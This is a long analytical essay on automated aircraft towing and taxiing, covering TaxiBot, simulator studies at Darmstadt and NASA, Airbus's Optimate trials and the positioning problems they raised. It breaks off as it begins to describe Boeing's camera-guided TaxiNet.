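The clearest case is the engine start. With TaxiBot, pilots start the engines near the runway instead of around the time of pushback, so the checklists have to move too. Metz says the crew can start the engines while the tug is still pulling, which avoids a stop. Schiphol describes starting them after the tug has uncoupled, which is simpler but makes the aircraft wait for the engines to warm up.

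In either case the pilots need to know how many minutes remain before takeoff, because starting the engines too early wastes the fuel that the tug was meant to save, and starting them too late holds up the departure queue. An engine that fails to start also causes more trouble beside the runway than at the gate.

Metz, who works for the supplier, says pilots can learn to steer the tug from a computer course of less than 40 minutes, with no simulator session, and find it "very, very natural" to use. Simulator experiments are a better guide to how pilots perform with automated towing. Even a short course is hard to arrange for everyone who might need it, a group that in Schiphol's feasibility study includes the crews of foreign airlines that seldom visit. In December 2024, the airport hoped to have all Boeing 737 pilots at KLM and Transavia trained by the second quarter of 2025.

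The drivers' course is longer, with theory and extensive practice at the airport. When the French border closed in 2020, the supplier continued the training by telephone, and one driver then taught all the others, including those who worked for a competitor. Schiphol had planned for two drivers but ended up with seven, because the pandemic left drivers with less to do. Drivers are normally hard to find. A pushback occupies a driver for a few minutes, but a tow to the Polderbaan takes about 20 minutes, plus the drive back, and the driver is only watching for most of that time.

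With TaxiBot, ground controllers can merge the pushback and taxi clearances into a single call, since the aircraft no longer stops in between to release the tug. But they also have to plan for stops to uncouple the tug, and for empty tugs driving back against the flow of departures.

AEON, an EU research project, studied this problem with controllers in a simulation of Paris Charles de Gaulle. CORDIS's *Advanced Engine Off Navigation* reports that controllers need to know which aircraft are under tow and what each can do. The project proposed a new job, the tug fleet manager, who uses software to assign tugs to flights and reassigns them when flights run late. Six controllers tried the arrangement in pairs, with one directing ground traffic and the other managing the tugs, and swapped roles after half an hour. The project also calculated speed profiles, the speeds an aircraft should hold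 on each part of its route to avoid conflicts, but it could not test what happens when pilots receive and try to follow them.

### Tugs that would steer themselves

A tug that steers itself could ease driver shortages and slow handovers. The TaxiBot patent includes an autonomous mode in which an airport control centre directs the tug, preferably with the pilot able to override it. In 2020 Metz spoke of a "strong ambition" to make the tug autonomous, but said that rules on driverless vehicles crossing taxiways were an obstacle.

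In 2015, researchers at NASA, Lockheed Martin and two universities worked out a fuller version. In *Self-Driving Aircraft Towing Vehicles*, Morris, Chang and colleagues objected that TaxiBot adds to the pilot's workload and requires extra cockpit controls. The second objection was largely mistaken because TaxiBot uses the existing tiller and brakes, although Airbus aircraft need a small modification in their electronics bay.

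In their own proposal, a central planner sends a tug to a gate with a time and a route. The tug waits for a signal from the ground marshal, checks for obstacles with lidar and cameras, and attaches itself to the nose wheel. Once the marshal and the flight crew both signal that they are ready, it pushes the aircraft back and tows it to the runway. It then detaches, notifies the crew through a cockpit display, and returns to its depot. The tug follows the planner's route but adjusts its own speed to keep clear of other traffic.

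The supervisor would be a controller on the apron or in the tower, with a workstation that combines an extended ASDE-X display, live video from the tugs and electronic flight strips. The controller could confirm or change routes and send emergency commands, for example if an aircraft landed on the wrong runway while a tug was towing another aircraft across it. To help, the controller would have to notice one tug among a fleet within seconds, possibly at rush hour. Morris and colleagues recognised this difficulty and designed the display mainly to manage workload, support awareness and encourage appropriate trust in the automation. They had scanned a gate with lidar and begun work on a traffic simulator, but the tug was still a proposal.

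Their plan also left braking unresolved. In a review of automated vehicles for airports, the US National Academies judged that an automated tug to the runway was not yet feasible because a pilot in the cockpit has to brake the aircraft. Unless the tug is linked to the aircraft's brakes, a pilot who no longer steers would still have to watch the route closely enough to stop in time.

A more cautious design, from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, is an electric tug that uses lidar, radar and cameras to avoid collisions (Levy, Pretorian and colleagues, 2026, *Conceptual design of an electric semi-autonomous taxiing system for commercial aviation*). It would be fully autonomous only when no aircraft is attached. This suggests that a person would have some role in the tow, but the abstract does not specify whether that would be the pilot, a driver in the cab or a remote operator. The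 empty return trip is easier to automate because the tug is then a light vehicle that can stop with its own brakes. Automating that trip would also remove one of the two reasons for keeping a driver aboard TaxiBot.

Levy and colleagues estimate that using the system for all flights at Boston Logan Airport would save $37 million a year in fuel and $1.4 million in ground crew costs, but add $2.17 million in electricity costs. On these figures, nearly all the savings come from switching off the engines, which a TaxiBot with a driver in the cab already allows.

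## Simulator experiments with pilots on automated and timed taxiing

With TaxiBot, the pilot still steers, brakes and keeps a lookout. A tug that did more of this work would free some of the pilot's attention, but might also leave the pilot with little to do except watch the tug. Researchers at the Technische Universität Darmstadt in Germany and at NASA's Ames Research Center in California put airline pilots in taxi simulators to find out how such changes would affect them.

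Both groups were studying timed taxiing, in which an aircraft has to reach points on its route at set times. Pilots today receive a route and choose their own speed. If every aircraft kept to a speed profile, controllers could plan for aircraft to roll through junctions and across runways without stopping. *Flight-Deck Surface Trajectory-Based Operations* (Foyle, Hooey and colleagues, 2015) cites earlier NASA work showing that an aircraft takes twice as long to cross a runway from a standstill as when already rolling. The difficulty is keeping the aircraft on the profile while someone still looks out of the window.

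### The Darmstadt towing experiment

*Automation Concept for Cockpit Crew Integration into Trajectory-Based Dispatch Towing* (Bernatzky, 2019), from Darmstadt, proposed a more automated TaxiBot that would follow a speed profile from a central traffic computer. The tug would accelerate and gently slow the aircraft by itself. As with today's TaxiBot, stronger braking would need the aircraft's own brakes, to protect the nose gear. In the simulation, either the pilot pressed the brake pedals when a display showed that braking was needed, or the automation applied the brakes. Steering was also either manual, with the tiller, or automatic. In all four combinations, the pilot could override the automation with the tiller or the pedals.

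Twenty-four airline pilots took part between May and September 2017. Eleven were captains, and the group averaged about 8,000 hours of airline flying. The simulator reproduced an Airbus A320 cockpit but did not move. Each pilot made four towed runs, one for each combination, and one conventional run on the aircraft's engines with no speed requirement. The route covered 3.7 km of a simulated Frankfurt Airport, from a gate to the stop bar at runway 18. A towed run took a little over nine minutes.

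Every pilot did the towed runs in a different order, and each of the 24 possible orders occurred once, which evens out the effects of practice and fatigue. The conventional run always came last, when the pilots were most practiced and probably most tired, so comparisons with it are less reliable.

A tablet at the edge of the pilot's view displayed a moving map, the state of the connection to the tug, and two large markers for the actual and target speeds. When the pilot had to brake, the tablet made a sound and the background behind the markers turned from black to white. Bernatzky arrived at this design after testing four others with five pilots. The pilots reacted fastest to a spoken instruction or a plain "BRAKE" message. They took over three seconds on average to react to more detailed displays, although they found a comparison of actual and target speed the most intuitive of the visual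 designs. The final version combines these findings by using the sound to attract attention and the markers to show how hard to brake.

Bernatzky measured precision as the greatest distance by which the aircraft ran ahead of its target position. To test traffic awareness, Bernatzky had the pilot press a button on seeing a diamond-shaped object, which appeared on the route about 250 metres ahead every 20 to 30 seconds. Questionnaires covered workload, usability and acceptance.

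The pilots had instructions to prioritize the route, then the target speed, then the diamonds. In real taxiing, avoiding a collision comes first. The reaction times therefore measure the pilots' spare attention better than how well they would watch for traffic. The diamonds also appeared straight ahead, whereas a baggage cart may come from the side.

### What automatic braking and steering changed

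The table compares automatic with manual control across the four towed combinations. A p-value below 0.05 counts as statistically significant.

| Measure | Effect of automatic braking | Effect of automatic steering |
|---|---|---|
| Greatest position error | Much smaller | No significant effect (p = 0.40 with manual braking, 0.95 with automatic braking) |
| Average time to notice an object | No significant effect (p = 0.33) | No significant effect (p = 0.17) |
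| Usability score | No significant effect (p = 0.16) | No significant effect (p = 0.17) |

Automatic braking was more precise, but this was almost inevitable, as Bernatzky acknowledges. The display cued pilots to brake at the moment when the automation would have started braking, so they could only brake later. Pilots who braked by hand also did well, which is more informative. The greatest error averaged less than 7 metres in every combination, well below the 22 metres that Bernatzky calculated as critical for normal spacing between aircraft.

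One pilot nevertheless exceeded 22 metres, and five others exceeded 11. All six deviated on purpose. Four said they preferred to brake smoothly for the passengers' comfort, and the other two were testing how the system would respond. A traffic planner that relies on manual braking would have to allow for pilots who deliberately depart from its plan.

Bernatzky expected automatic steering to make braking less precise, on the theory that a pilot with too little to do becomes less alert. The results did not support this, at least over nine minutes.

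The average time pilots took to notice an object over a whole run did not differ significantly between the four towed combinations and conventional taxiing (p = 0.34). But several pilots said the tablet took a lot of their attention while they were braking, so Bernatzky added a separate test of the manual braking phases. Pilots took over a second longer to notice an object during these phases than at other times (p < 0.01, a large effect).

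This is the experiment's most important finding about safety, but the evidence for it is weaker than the p-value suggests. Bernatzky devised the test after the planned comparison had found nothing. The test also compares the manual braking phases with everything else, including long stretches at constant speed when pilots had less to do. Comparing manual and automatic braking on similar stretches would have isolated the tablet's effect better. The tablet is still a likely cause, since pilots rated it as more distracting when they steered and braked by hand than when the tug did both (p = 0.01). The abstract of Bernatzky's dissertation says that automatic braking improved traffic awareness in general, but the run averages do not support this.

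The evidence on workload is more limited. The pilots filled in a NASA questionnaire after each run, but Bernatzky plotted the scores without testing the differences between modes. In written comments, one pilot said that following the speed profile by hand took more mental capacity than ordinary taxiing, and several described full automation as the greatest relief.

Pilots rated the usability of all five modes between good and excellent, with no significant difference between them. The choice of automation may still matter to pilots, because a sample of 24 could easily miss a modest effect, and the estimated effects of both steering and braking on usability were close to medium by statistical convention.

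### Why braking should come before steering

Bernatzky recommends removing the manual braking phases and sees no need, from the pilot's point of view, to automate steering. Automatic steering might still be useful if airlines gave pilots extra tasks during the taxi or flew with only one pilot.

There are two ways to remove manual braking. Manufacturers could modify aircraft so that the automation can apply the brakes. This would be reliable but expensive, and the tug would lose its main advantage, which is that it works with existing airliners. The cheaper way is to plan gentler speed profiles. In the experiment, the tug could slow the aircraft by up to 0.4 metres per second squared without help, but the profiles included sudden decelerations of 1.2 metres per second squared, three times as much. If planners stayed within the tug's limit, the pilot would need to brake only in an emergency.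 However, aircraft would react more slowly to changes in traffic, and Bernatzky leaves the question of how much capacity an airport would lose to later simulations.

Speed control is the better task to automate first, but only if the airport wants timed taxiing. The braking phases were distracting because the pilot had to match a speed that someone else had chosen. When pilots taxied conventionally, they had no target speed display to follow, and they noticed objects about as quickly as with any of the automated combinations. These results don't show that automation would make ordinary, untimed taxiing safer.

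The pilots also expected automatic speed control to improve fuel efficiency, taxi time and predictability more than automatic steering would, although the difference for safety was not significant. Their willingness to hand over either task was only slightly above neutral. Those who expected automatic speed control to improve safety were more willing to accept it (a correlation of 0.55). A general liking for automation could explain both answers, so persuading pilots of the safety benefit might not make them more willing to accept it.

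Several pilots disliked sharing control with the automation. When they steered and the braking was automatic, they found it hard to take a turn without knowing when the tug would slow down, and some could see no reason for the braking. They preferred either to hand over everything or to taxi the aircraft themselves. This preference is hard to reconcile with the advice to automate speed control alone. A tug that slowed gently and predictably might meet the objection, since much of the complaint was about unexpected braking.

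### Attention under full automation

Some pilots wrote that they had more capacity to watch for traffic and stay aware of the situation when the tug both steered and braked. Others wrote that their eyes wandered, they lost concentration or they found the run tiring. One pilot wondered whether a crew could still steer if the system failed.

The experiment cannot settle that question because it included no planned failures. Bernatzky had told the pilots in the briefing that they would not need to override an automatic function because of an abnormal event. The nearest thing to a takeover was unplanned. One pilot, who was steering by hand while the automation controlled the brakes, had trouble keeping to the route. Slowing the aircraft with the pedals solved the problem, but the pilot said afterwards that he had not realised he was allowed to brake without a prompt. This single case is weak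 evidence, but it suggests that a pilot whose assigned task is steering may hesitate to use the brakes, even though the pedals always work.

The conditions were also easier than in real taxiing. The simulated airport had perfect daytime visibility and no other traffic, and the pilots had no radio calls to answer, no engines to start and no colleague to coordinate with. They did a practice run and five test runs within about an hour and a half, while the equipment was still new to them. Complacency tends to develop after many uneventful trips, so an experiment this short would probably underestimate it. The pilots had also volunteered, unpaid, in response to e-mails and notices, and may have been more interested in automation than their colleagues.

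### NASA's experiments with speed commands

The NASA researchers instead gave pilots full manual control of the aircraft and had them meet the timing themselves. There is no agreed standard for how accurate the timing must be, but Foyle and colleagues suggest that an aircraft might need to arrive within 15 seconds of its required time.

In the simplest method, the controller gives the pilot a speed along with the route. A pilot with only a speed to follow can see how far the aircraft is from that speed at any moment, but not how much time it has gained or lost since the start. In a 2006 experiment summarised by Foyle and colleagues, 18 pilots had an average speed to hold, an arrival time to meet, or both, with matching readouts. On average, they arrived 23 seconds early when the task called for 10 knots and 9 seconds late when it called for 22 knots.

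Foyle and colleagues then ran three experiments in a simulator modelled on a Boeing 737, at a simulated Dallas/Fort Worth Airport. In the first, eight pilots followed speed commands on routes with one, three or five timed points. At 22 knots, they fell furthest behind on routes with a single timed point at the end. More timed points reduced the error because it was counted afresh at each one.

The second experiment was much more demanding for its 18 pilots, who had to speed up and slow down at a fixed rate and, in half of the test conditions, stay within 1.5 knots of the commanded speed. If they strayed for more than five seconds, an automated controller's voice told them to check their speed. Their timing was very good, with an average error of six seconds or less. But an eye tracker showed that they looked at the speed reading 24% of the time with the 1.5-knot limit and 18% without it,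 compared with 8% when they taxied normally. Fourteen of the 18 thought that holding the required speed so closely would compromise safety in the real world.

In the third experiment, pilots no longer had to do the arithmetic. Software continually divided the remaining distance by the remaining time and displayed the result as the speed to aim for. With 1,000 metres and 200 seconds to go, for example, the advised speed is 5 metres per second, or about 10 knots. If the pilot then slows down for a while, the advised speed rises a little to make up the lost time. Because the advised speed adjusts for small errors, the pilot can wait to look at the display until the traffic allows.

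The eight pilots in this experiment arrived within 10 seconds of the required time on average in every condition. Compared with the pilots in the second experiment, they also reported that they less often looked at the display when they should have been looking outside. This evidence on attention is weaker than the eye-tracking result because it relies on the pilots' own ratings and compares different groups of pilots. The timing result has better support. In a separate study at NASA's Langley Research Center, Jones (2014) found that 12 airline crews with speed guidance and traffic displays arrived within 10 seconds on 98% of trials.

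### Keeping to a moving position

A pilot who reaches the runway on time may still have been early or late at every junction on the way. Tighter planning requires a target position for the aircraft at every moment. NASA's next displays showed this position on a moving map, inside a coloured band that moved along the route. Pilots had to keep the aircraft symbol within the band.

Bakowski, Hooey and colleagues (2015) tested bands that allowed the aircraft to be 15 or 30 seconds ahead of or behind schedule. Pilots stayed inside both bands more than 99% of the time. They looked out of the window 62% of the time with the narrower band and 66% with the wider one, compared with 81% in current practice. On a ten-minute taxi, the narrower band would mean nearly two extra minutes of looking inside the cockpit. The pilots still called this acceptable. Some of that time may have been useful, because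 a moving map can also help with navigation, but the map cannot replace seeing a person or an untracked vehicle.

The target speed in that study stayed constant throughout each run. *Flight Deck Surface Trajectory-Based Operations (STBO)*, by Bakowski, Hooey and Foyle (2017), reports a harder test in which the target speed changed two or five times per run. Twelve pilots taxied at a simulated Charlotte airport, each with the same member of the research team as first officer. The pilots used two sizes of band, and a dot that marked the target position without limits. The narrow band extended 50 metres either way, the same distance at which DLR's experimental planning software evaluates a new speed or route. The eye-tracking figures come from nine of the pilots.

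| Display | Average distance from target | Distance kept 95% of the time | Time inside the band | Time looking outside | Safety rating out of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Band of 50 m either way | 21 m | 53 m | 93.4% | 61.8% | 3.6 |
| Band of 123 m either way | 28 m | 76 m | 99.7% | 65.5% | 4.4 |
| Dot without a band | 29 m | 91 m | Not applicable | 65.2% | 3.9 |

The narrow band kept aircraft closer to their targets, but pilots rated it as significantly less safe than the wide one. The differences in time spent looking outside and in rated workload were not statistically significant. Some pilots satisfied the rule without following its intention by driving at the very front of the narrow band, with only the tail of the aircraft symbol inside it, so that they would not fall behind if the target sped up.

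Two pilots using the narrow band stopped for traffic that crossed their route. The researchers had not expected this and replaced the two runs with average values. That is reasonable for comparing displays, but taxiing pilots have to be ready to stop for crossing traffic. The second of the earlier experiments also included three abnormal runs per pilot, which the researchers left out of the timing analysis. As at Darmstadt, the main figures describe taxiing when nothing goes wrong.

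### From timed taxiing to automation

Pilots at Darmstadt came much closer to their target positions than the NASA pilots. Even with manual braking, their greatest error averaged less than 7 metres, while the NASA pilots were on average 21 metres from the target with the better display. The measurements are not directly comparable, because Bernatzky counted only errors in which the aircraft was ahead of its target. Most of the gap is probably due to the tug, which made all the small speed adjustments, so the pilots had to act only when strong braking was needed.

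In a 2017 presentation, *Towards Autonomous Airport Surface Operations*, NASA's team of Foyle, Hooey and Bakowski similarly concluded that a captain cannot keep closely to a set speed while also navigating and avoiding other traffic. They named timed taxiing as a candidate for automatic control, with the pilot remaining responsible for the safety of the aircraft and everyone aboard.

One of their open questions is whether such a pilot should approve every new route and speed or let the software load them automatically. With five speed changes in a single taxi, approving each one would bring back some of the looking down that automation is supposed to remove. Pilots would also need a display that shows at a glance what their aircraft is about to do, such as stop, turn or wait at a runway. The Darmstadt pilots who could not tell why their tug was braking had no such display.

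A problem with a passenger, the baggage or the flight computer could also prevent the crew from keeping to the schedule. The pilot might have to stop mid-taxi or go back to manual control, and the planning software would then have to reroute the aircraft behind. The presentation also lists hot brakes as a concern. A fully loaded Boeing 747-8 weighs about a million pounds, and airports are not flat. If the automation used the wheel brakes often to stay on schedule, they could be too hot to stop the aircraft safely during an abandoned takeoff. A profile gentle enough for a tug to follow without the aircraft's brakes would avoid both this problem and the distraction of manual braking.

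## Airbus's automated taxi trials

The Darmstadt and NASA pilots taxied in simulators, but Airbus has tested automated taxiing on real taxiways, first with an A350 airliner and later mostly with an electric truck that has an A350's controls. Its innovation subsidiary, Airbus UpNext, ran the ATTOL, DragonFly and Optimate projects in succession. Airbus presents Optimate as assistance for pilots, but the system can steer, accelerate and brake by itself.

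### ATTOL and DragonFly

Airbus ran the Autonomous Taxi, Take-Off and Landing (ATTOL) project from June 2018 to June 2020. The aim was to guide an airliner with cameras and image recognition instead of the radio beams that automatic landing normally relies on. When the project ended, Airbus (2020) announced that an aircraft had taxied, taken off and landed this way. Of more than 500 flights, about 450 only collected video for developing the software. Six flights tested the automation, each with five takeoffs and landings.

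The announcement gives no similar count for taxiing. According to AirInsight, the camera-guided taxi tests had not yet begun at the start of 2020, so they must have taken place within less than six months. ATTOL showed that an airliner could taxi by camera, but not how reliably. The crew's role is clearer in the first automatic takeoff, in December 2019. In FlightGlobal's account, test pilot Yann Beaufils said the pilots moved the thrust levers to the takeoff setting and then monitored the aircraft.

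DragonFly automated less of the taxi. At Toulouse-Blagnac airport, an A350-1000 alerted the crew to obstacles, helped them control their speed, and guided them to the runway with an airport map. Airbus (2023) does not mention automatic steering on the ground. In flight, the aircraft could plan an emergency diversion, contact controllers and land if a pilot became incapacitated. Flight tests began in July 2022, and the system needed adjusting until the end of that year. AirInsight reported that the project's head, Isabelle Lacaze, told reporters the work was not easy.

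### The truck with A350 controls

Optimate began in late 2023, and Airbus presented it publicly in May 2024. Most of the testing used an electric truck the size of a delivery van, which UpNext developed with the Israeli vehicle maker Ree Automotive. An undated Aerospace America article, evidently from 2025, describes how it works. The truck has a steering wheel and can drive on ordinary roads, but a button switches it to aircraft mode. Two pilots then use tillers and pedals from an Airbus cockpit, with simulated displays in front of them, while an engineer in the back monitors the equipment. According to Airbus, the truck costs less to run than an airliner, emits less carbon dioxide, and leaves the company's test pilots free for other work.

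The truck's lidar, radar and cameras detect its surroundings. Satellite positioning and inertial sensors, which measure the truck's movements, help locate it. Reuters' *Truck with Airbus A350 controls showcases automated taxiing* (2024) reported that the onboard computers guide the truck to a chosen place, accelerating and braking as needed. Jonathan Rigaud, who leads Optimate, compares the system's functions to a car's cruise control, lane assist and automatic braking. The software is meant to keep the vehicle on the taxiway, stop it from crossing a runway in front of other traffic, and brake before a collision.

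Matthieu Gallas, UpNext's head of automation research, told Reuters that copying car technology would not work, because the aircraft's tasks are more critical and more complicated. One difference is size. The collision software treats the truck as if it had the A350-1000's 64.7-metre wingspan, so a bus parked 30 metres to one side counts as an obstacle. This lets the team test wingtip protection without risking damage to a wing. But a truck cannot reproduce the braking of an airliner that may weigh more than 300 tonnes, the slow response of its engines, or the path of its main wheels in a turn.

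The truck first drove near UpNext's headquarters and then at Toulouse-Blagnac, where it simulated a departure from a gate and taxied automatically across the airfield. In 2025 the team took it to Paris Charles de Gaulle, where its pilots pushed back from the terminal gates, followed controllers' taxi instructions, and moved through normal traffic under the call sign OPTI-1. Unlike the fire trucks at LaGuardia, the truck had a transponder, and it appeared on controllers' screens as an aircraft in some tests and as a ground vehicle in others.

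The team also tested software that predicts traffic and proposes a taxi route, much as a navigation app does for a driver. Controllers could accept or refuse the proposal. This changes the controller's job less than DLR's AutoTraMICS, which plans for every aircraft together, but it might not scale well. The quickest route for one aircraft may hold up others, and a controller who received a separate proposal from every cockpit would have to work out which were compatible.

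### Why satellite positioning was not good enough

Rigaud told FlightGlobal in an undated interview from about spring 2025 that the tests showed GPS lacks sufficient "robustness and integrity" for automated taxiing. Robustness is whether positioning keeps working in bad conditions, such as when a terminal building blocks or reflects the signals. Integrity is how far the crew can trust the position, including whether the system warns them in time when the position is wrong. Both differ from accuracy, which is how close the calculated position normally is to the true one. Bursík and colleagues had raised the same concern about integrity in 2017.

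Deliberate interference with satellite signals has since become a more visible problem. Jamming drowns out the signals, and a receiver can usually detect the loss. Spoofing replaces them with false signals, which is worse for integrity because the receiver may keep reporting a precise but wrong position.

Taxiing also requires more accurate positioning than flight. Pierre Bizet, an UpNext engineer and one of the truck's pilots, told Aerospace America that taxi software needs positions to the centimetre, whereas metres are enough for avoiding collisions in flight. If the calculated positions of two aircraft are each wrong by three metres, the calculated distance between them could be wrong by six metres. This hardly matters in the air, because controllers normally keep airliners miles apart or separated vertically by a thousand feet. On a crowded apron, six metres may be the entire gap between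 a wingtip and the tail of a parked aircraft.

The software also needs the aircraft's precise heading. An A350-1000's wingtip is about 32 metres from the fuselage centreline, so a one-degree heading error shifts the wingtip's calculated position by more than half a metre.

Not every function needs centimetre precision. Pilots steering by eye do not follow the centreline that closely, and the taxiway is wide enough to allow for their deviations. An aircraft stopping at the line before a runway could tolerate an error of a metre or two, but a rare error of fifty metres with no warning could put it on the runway, so integrity matters more than accuracy for that function. Bizet's centimetre precision matters most when an aircraft has to pass close to an object. Lidar can help there because it measures the distance to the object directly, without first locating the aircraft and the object on a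 map.

Airbus combines several sources of position data, an approach called sensor fusion. Min (2026), in *Airbus at Vivatech*, reports that the team has tested visual navigation on the ground and quantum sensors, as well as ways to avoid depending on any single system. A quantum sensor detects changes in motion from their effect on atoms. It needs no outside signal, so nobody can jam it. But it measures movement, not position, and its small errors add up over time, so another source has to correct it now and then, such as a camera that recognises a known sign.

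Fusion works best when the sources fail for different reasons. Jamming affects the satellite receiver but not the lidar. Heavy rain and fog can degrade both the camera and the lidar, and Rigaud hopes the system will help pilots in these conditions. Radar works better in rain and fog but gives a coarser picture. Researchers have measured in more detail than Airbus has published how far camera errors can take an aircraft off course.

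### Collision avoidance aboard the aircraft

To prevent a collision, the software has to detect an object, estimate whether it is moving, and compare its likely path with the space the aircraft's body and wings are about to pass through. UpNext chose a lidar from the US company Aeva that measures an object's speed as well as its distance, which helps the software distinguish a parked baggage cart from one that is pulling out.

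The sensors must detect obstacles far ahead. An aircraft taxiing at 30 knots needs about 100 metres to stop if it brakes at 1.2 metres per second squared, the stronger rate in the Darmstadt experiment. DragonFly's audio alert left the braking to the pilots. Each second they took to react would have added another 15 metres, and automatic braking removes most of that delay.

False alarms are more serious when the system brakes automatically than when it only sounds an alert. A pilot can look up and ignore a mistaken alert, but mistaken braking stops the aircraft, possibly with cabin crew on their feet or the tail still over a runway. Airbus describes Optimate's protections as "overridable". Pilots need that ability, but deciding when to use it is hard. If the aircraft brakes for no visible reason, the software may have made a mistake, or it may have found an object near a wingtip that the pilot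 cannot see from the cockpit. Pilots would need a display of what the software had detected before they could override it confidently.

Automatic steering should make collisions easier to predict because the software has the aircraft's planned path. When a pilot steers, the software must estimate when the next turn will begin and how tight it will be. This is a better argument for automating steering than anything in the Darmstadt results. However, a warning system that works with manual steering could be available on existing airliners much sooner.

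Runway protection requires information that onboard sensors cannot supply. A landing jet may be several kilometres away, far beyond the range of lidar, when a taxiing aircraft must either cross the runway or hold, so the jet's position has to arrive by radio. Airbus wants aircraft to eventually exchange such information automatically with each other and the tower, and then to respond or alert the crew. Until all traffic takes part, some aircraft and vehicles will be missing from the shared data. Lidar might detect a missing truck if it is nearby, but would not detect an aircraft on final approach.

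Reuters compared the project's aims with the collision in Tokyo in January 2024, when a landing A350 hit a coast guard plane that appeared to have strayed onto the runway. Airbus declined to comment on the accident. A system of this kind could have helped by stopping an aircraft short of the runway only if it had been aboard the coast guard plane. On the A350, it would have protected other traffic while the A350 was taxiing, but would not have kept the runway clear for its landing.

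### From the truck to the A350-1000

Published accounts differ on how many hours of testing Optimate did and on whether its software moved from the truck to an aircraft. The hours differ because the accounts date from different stages of the project. The latest, *Airbus UpNext Completes Optimate Automated Ground Operations Campaign* (Comoglio, 2026), reported on 10 October that the three-year project had finished with 500 hours on the tarmac.

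| Date | Source | Hours of testing | Status of the A350-1000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | Airbus | "Thousands" planned | Automated taxi demonstration due by the end of 2024 |
| About spring 2025 | FlightGlobal | More than 150 | Ground tests in March; flights planned for early 2026 |
| Later in 2025 | Aerospace America | 250 | Not yet clear whether the taxi and anti-collision software would move to it |
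| June 2026 | Min | More than 400 | Rigaud was beginning to see what to put in current and future aircraft |
| October 2026 | Comoglio | 500 | Project finished |

The totals rise steadily, so they are probably running counts. The 250 hours cover Charles de Gaulle, Toulouse-Blagnac and a private Airbus airfield next to it. The later totals may include hours from the A350 as well as the truck, because the A350 was also taking part by then. Either way, 500 hours is well short of the thousands Airbus had expected from the truck alone.

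The sources are harder to reconcile on whether the A350 used the automatic taxiing software. Rigaud told FlightGlobal that the team had put the best concepts, "together with the algorithm behind them", into the A350, and that the aircraft had done ground tests in real traffic in March. AviTrader's *Aeva® 4D LiDAR chosen by Airbus UpNext for Optimate project* (May 2025) also said the new lidar units were on both the truck and the A350-1000. But after the Paris tests, Aerospace America still considered it unclear whether the automatic taxiing and anti-collision software would be moved to the aircraft.

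Both could be right. "The best concepts" implies that some were left out, and an aircraft can carry new sensors, calculate its position and display warnings while a pilot steers it by hand. The March tests probably used some of Optimate's software, but they are not good evidence that the A350 steered itself along a taxiway, as an A350 apparently had for ATTOL five years earlier.

Airbus planned to end the trials with a fully automated gate-to-gate mission, including a simulated diversion for bad weather. FlightGlobal expected these flights to begin in early 2026. In June that year, Airbus' *Computer vision automated landing and embedded AI for tomorrow's cockpits* (2026) still described the mission as a future step, the last in the research before decisions about certification and production. The 500 hours that Comoglio reported four months later were on the ground, so they do not show that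 the A350 flew the mission.

### Assistance and automation

When it launched Optimate, Airbus (2024) said it wanted aircraft to become "smart and reliable assistants to pilots" and named automatic taxiing as a key objective. Rigaud told Min in 2026 that pilots would still make the decisions and that automation would help by giving them better information.

"Assistance" is a fair description of the airport map, the obstacle alerts and the advice on diversions, but not of software that steers and brakes. Lane keeping, speed control or emergency braking may count as assistance when a driver uses only one of them, but together they cover all the routine handling of the vehicle. A pilot who uses them together supervises the aircraft rather than operating it moment by moment.

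On EASA's scale, the advice alone would be Level 1, but the complete Optimate system also steers and brakes, which would put it at Level 2A or above, like Boeing's auto-taxi system.

Airbus has a better case on authority. It wants to divide the work as in flight, where the autopilot controls the aircraft from a few seconds after takeoff and the pilots navigate, communicate and make decisions. On the ground, the crew would still communicate with controllers and could override the protections. In the planned diversion test, the system would pick an alternate airport and alert both the crew and air traffic control, but the crew would decide whether to go there.

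Even so, the pilots may not handle all of the communication. Optimate includes a virtual assistant that interprets controllers' clearances. If it misunderstood one, the pilots could approve a wrong route, believing the controller had given it. They would still have the final say, but to catch such an error they would need to have listened to the radio themselves. It is not clear whether the assistant would also reply to the controller, as Boeing's system does.

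Airbus told Reuters in 2024 that it had no plans to introduce autonomy in jetliners. Reuters distinguished autonomy from the automation in today's Airbus aircraft, which can only behave in predictable ways. That distinction is less clear for Optimate, which uses machine learning to recognise objects. In its June 2026 account, Airbus said its engineers must keep "absolute visibility" over every line of code in such systems. That is sensible but insufficient for a trained network, whose behaviour depends on numbers learned from examples, because an engineer can read all the code and still not know which unfamiliar vehicle the network will fail to recognise.

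The stated purpose also affects how much attention taxiing would require from pilots. Airbus expects the world's airliner fleet to double in twenty years while airports grow more slowly, and it argues that relieving pilots of taxiing would let them concentrate on important decisions. But pilots who used the spare attention for other tasks would be less ready to take over. Airbus' *Autonomous flight* lists Optimate alongside a project on changing how pilots divide their time during cruise, which suggests that airlines may find other uses for the attention that automation saves.

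### The unpublished results from Paris

Airbus declined to give Aerospace America any initial results from Charles de Gaulle or to say how it would measure success. The tests therefore show that controllers could fit the truck into the traffic of a very large airport, but not how well the software performed. Outsiders do not know how often it braked unnecessarily or missed a real obstacle, how large the worst position errors were, or how many of the proposed routes the controllers accepted.

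The number of hours cannot replace these figures. At 20 minutes per taxi, roughly the average Bizet gives for a two-hour flight, 500 hours is about 1,500 taxis. Even if the software had made no dangerous mistakes in that time, the true rate could still be as high as one in 500 taxis, at the usual 95% confidence level. At an airport like Schiphol, with several hundred departures a day, that could mean a dangerous mistake every day or two. The rate could be higher still, because this calculation assumes that every hour tested the same finished software, when the team was developing it throughout.

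The most useful missing figures for judging the pilot's new role are how often the truck's pilots had to take over and how much warning they had. Bizet and his colleagues knew the system well and were there to test it, so an airline crew taxiing in after a long night flight would probably be slower to notice a problem.

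## Camera-guided taxiing and the time left for a human to step in

Airbus has not published how often its taxi software makes mistakes. Much more is public about TaxiNet, an experimental Boeing system that steers an aircraft along a centreline using a single camera. Boeing developed it for a programme run by DARPA, the US defence research agency, and did not intend it for service. Since 2020, several university and industry teams have tried to make versions of it fail, nearly always in a flight simulator. Their results indicate roughly how far a camera-guided aircraft can stray and how much time a person would have to step in.

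### How TaxiNet steers

The camera looks forward from the right wing of a Cessna 208B Grand Caravan. From each image, a neural network estimates the cross-track error *p*, the aircraft's distance from the centreline in metres, and the heading error *θ*, the angle between the aircraft's direction and the centreline in degrees. Katz, Corso and colleagues (2021), in *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models*, give the control law that converts these estimates into a steering angle *φ*:

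*φ* = −0.74*p* − 0.44*θ*

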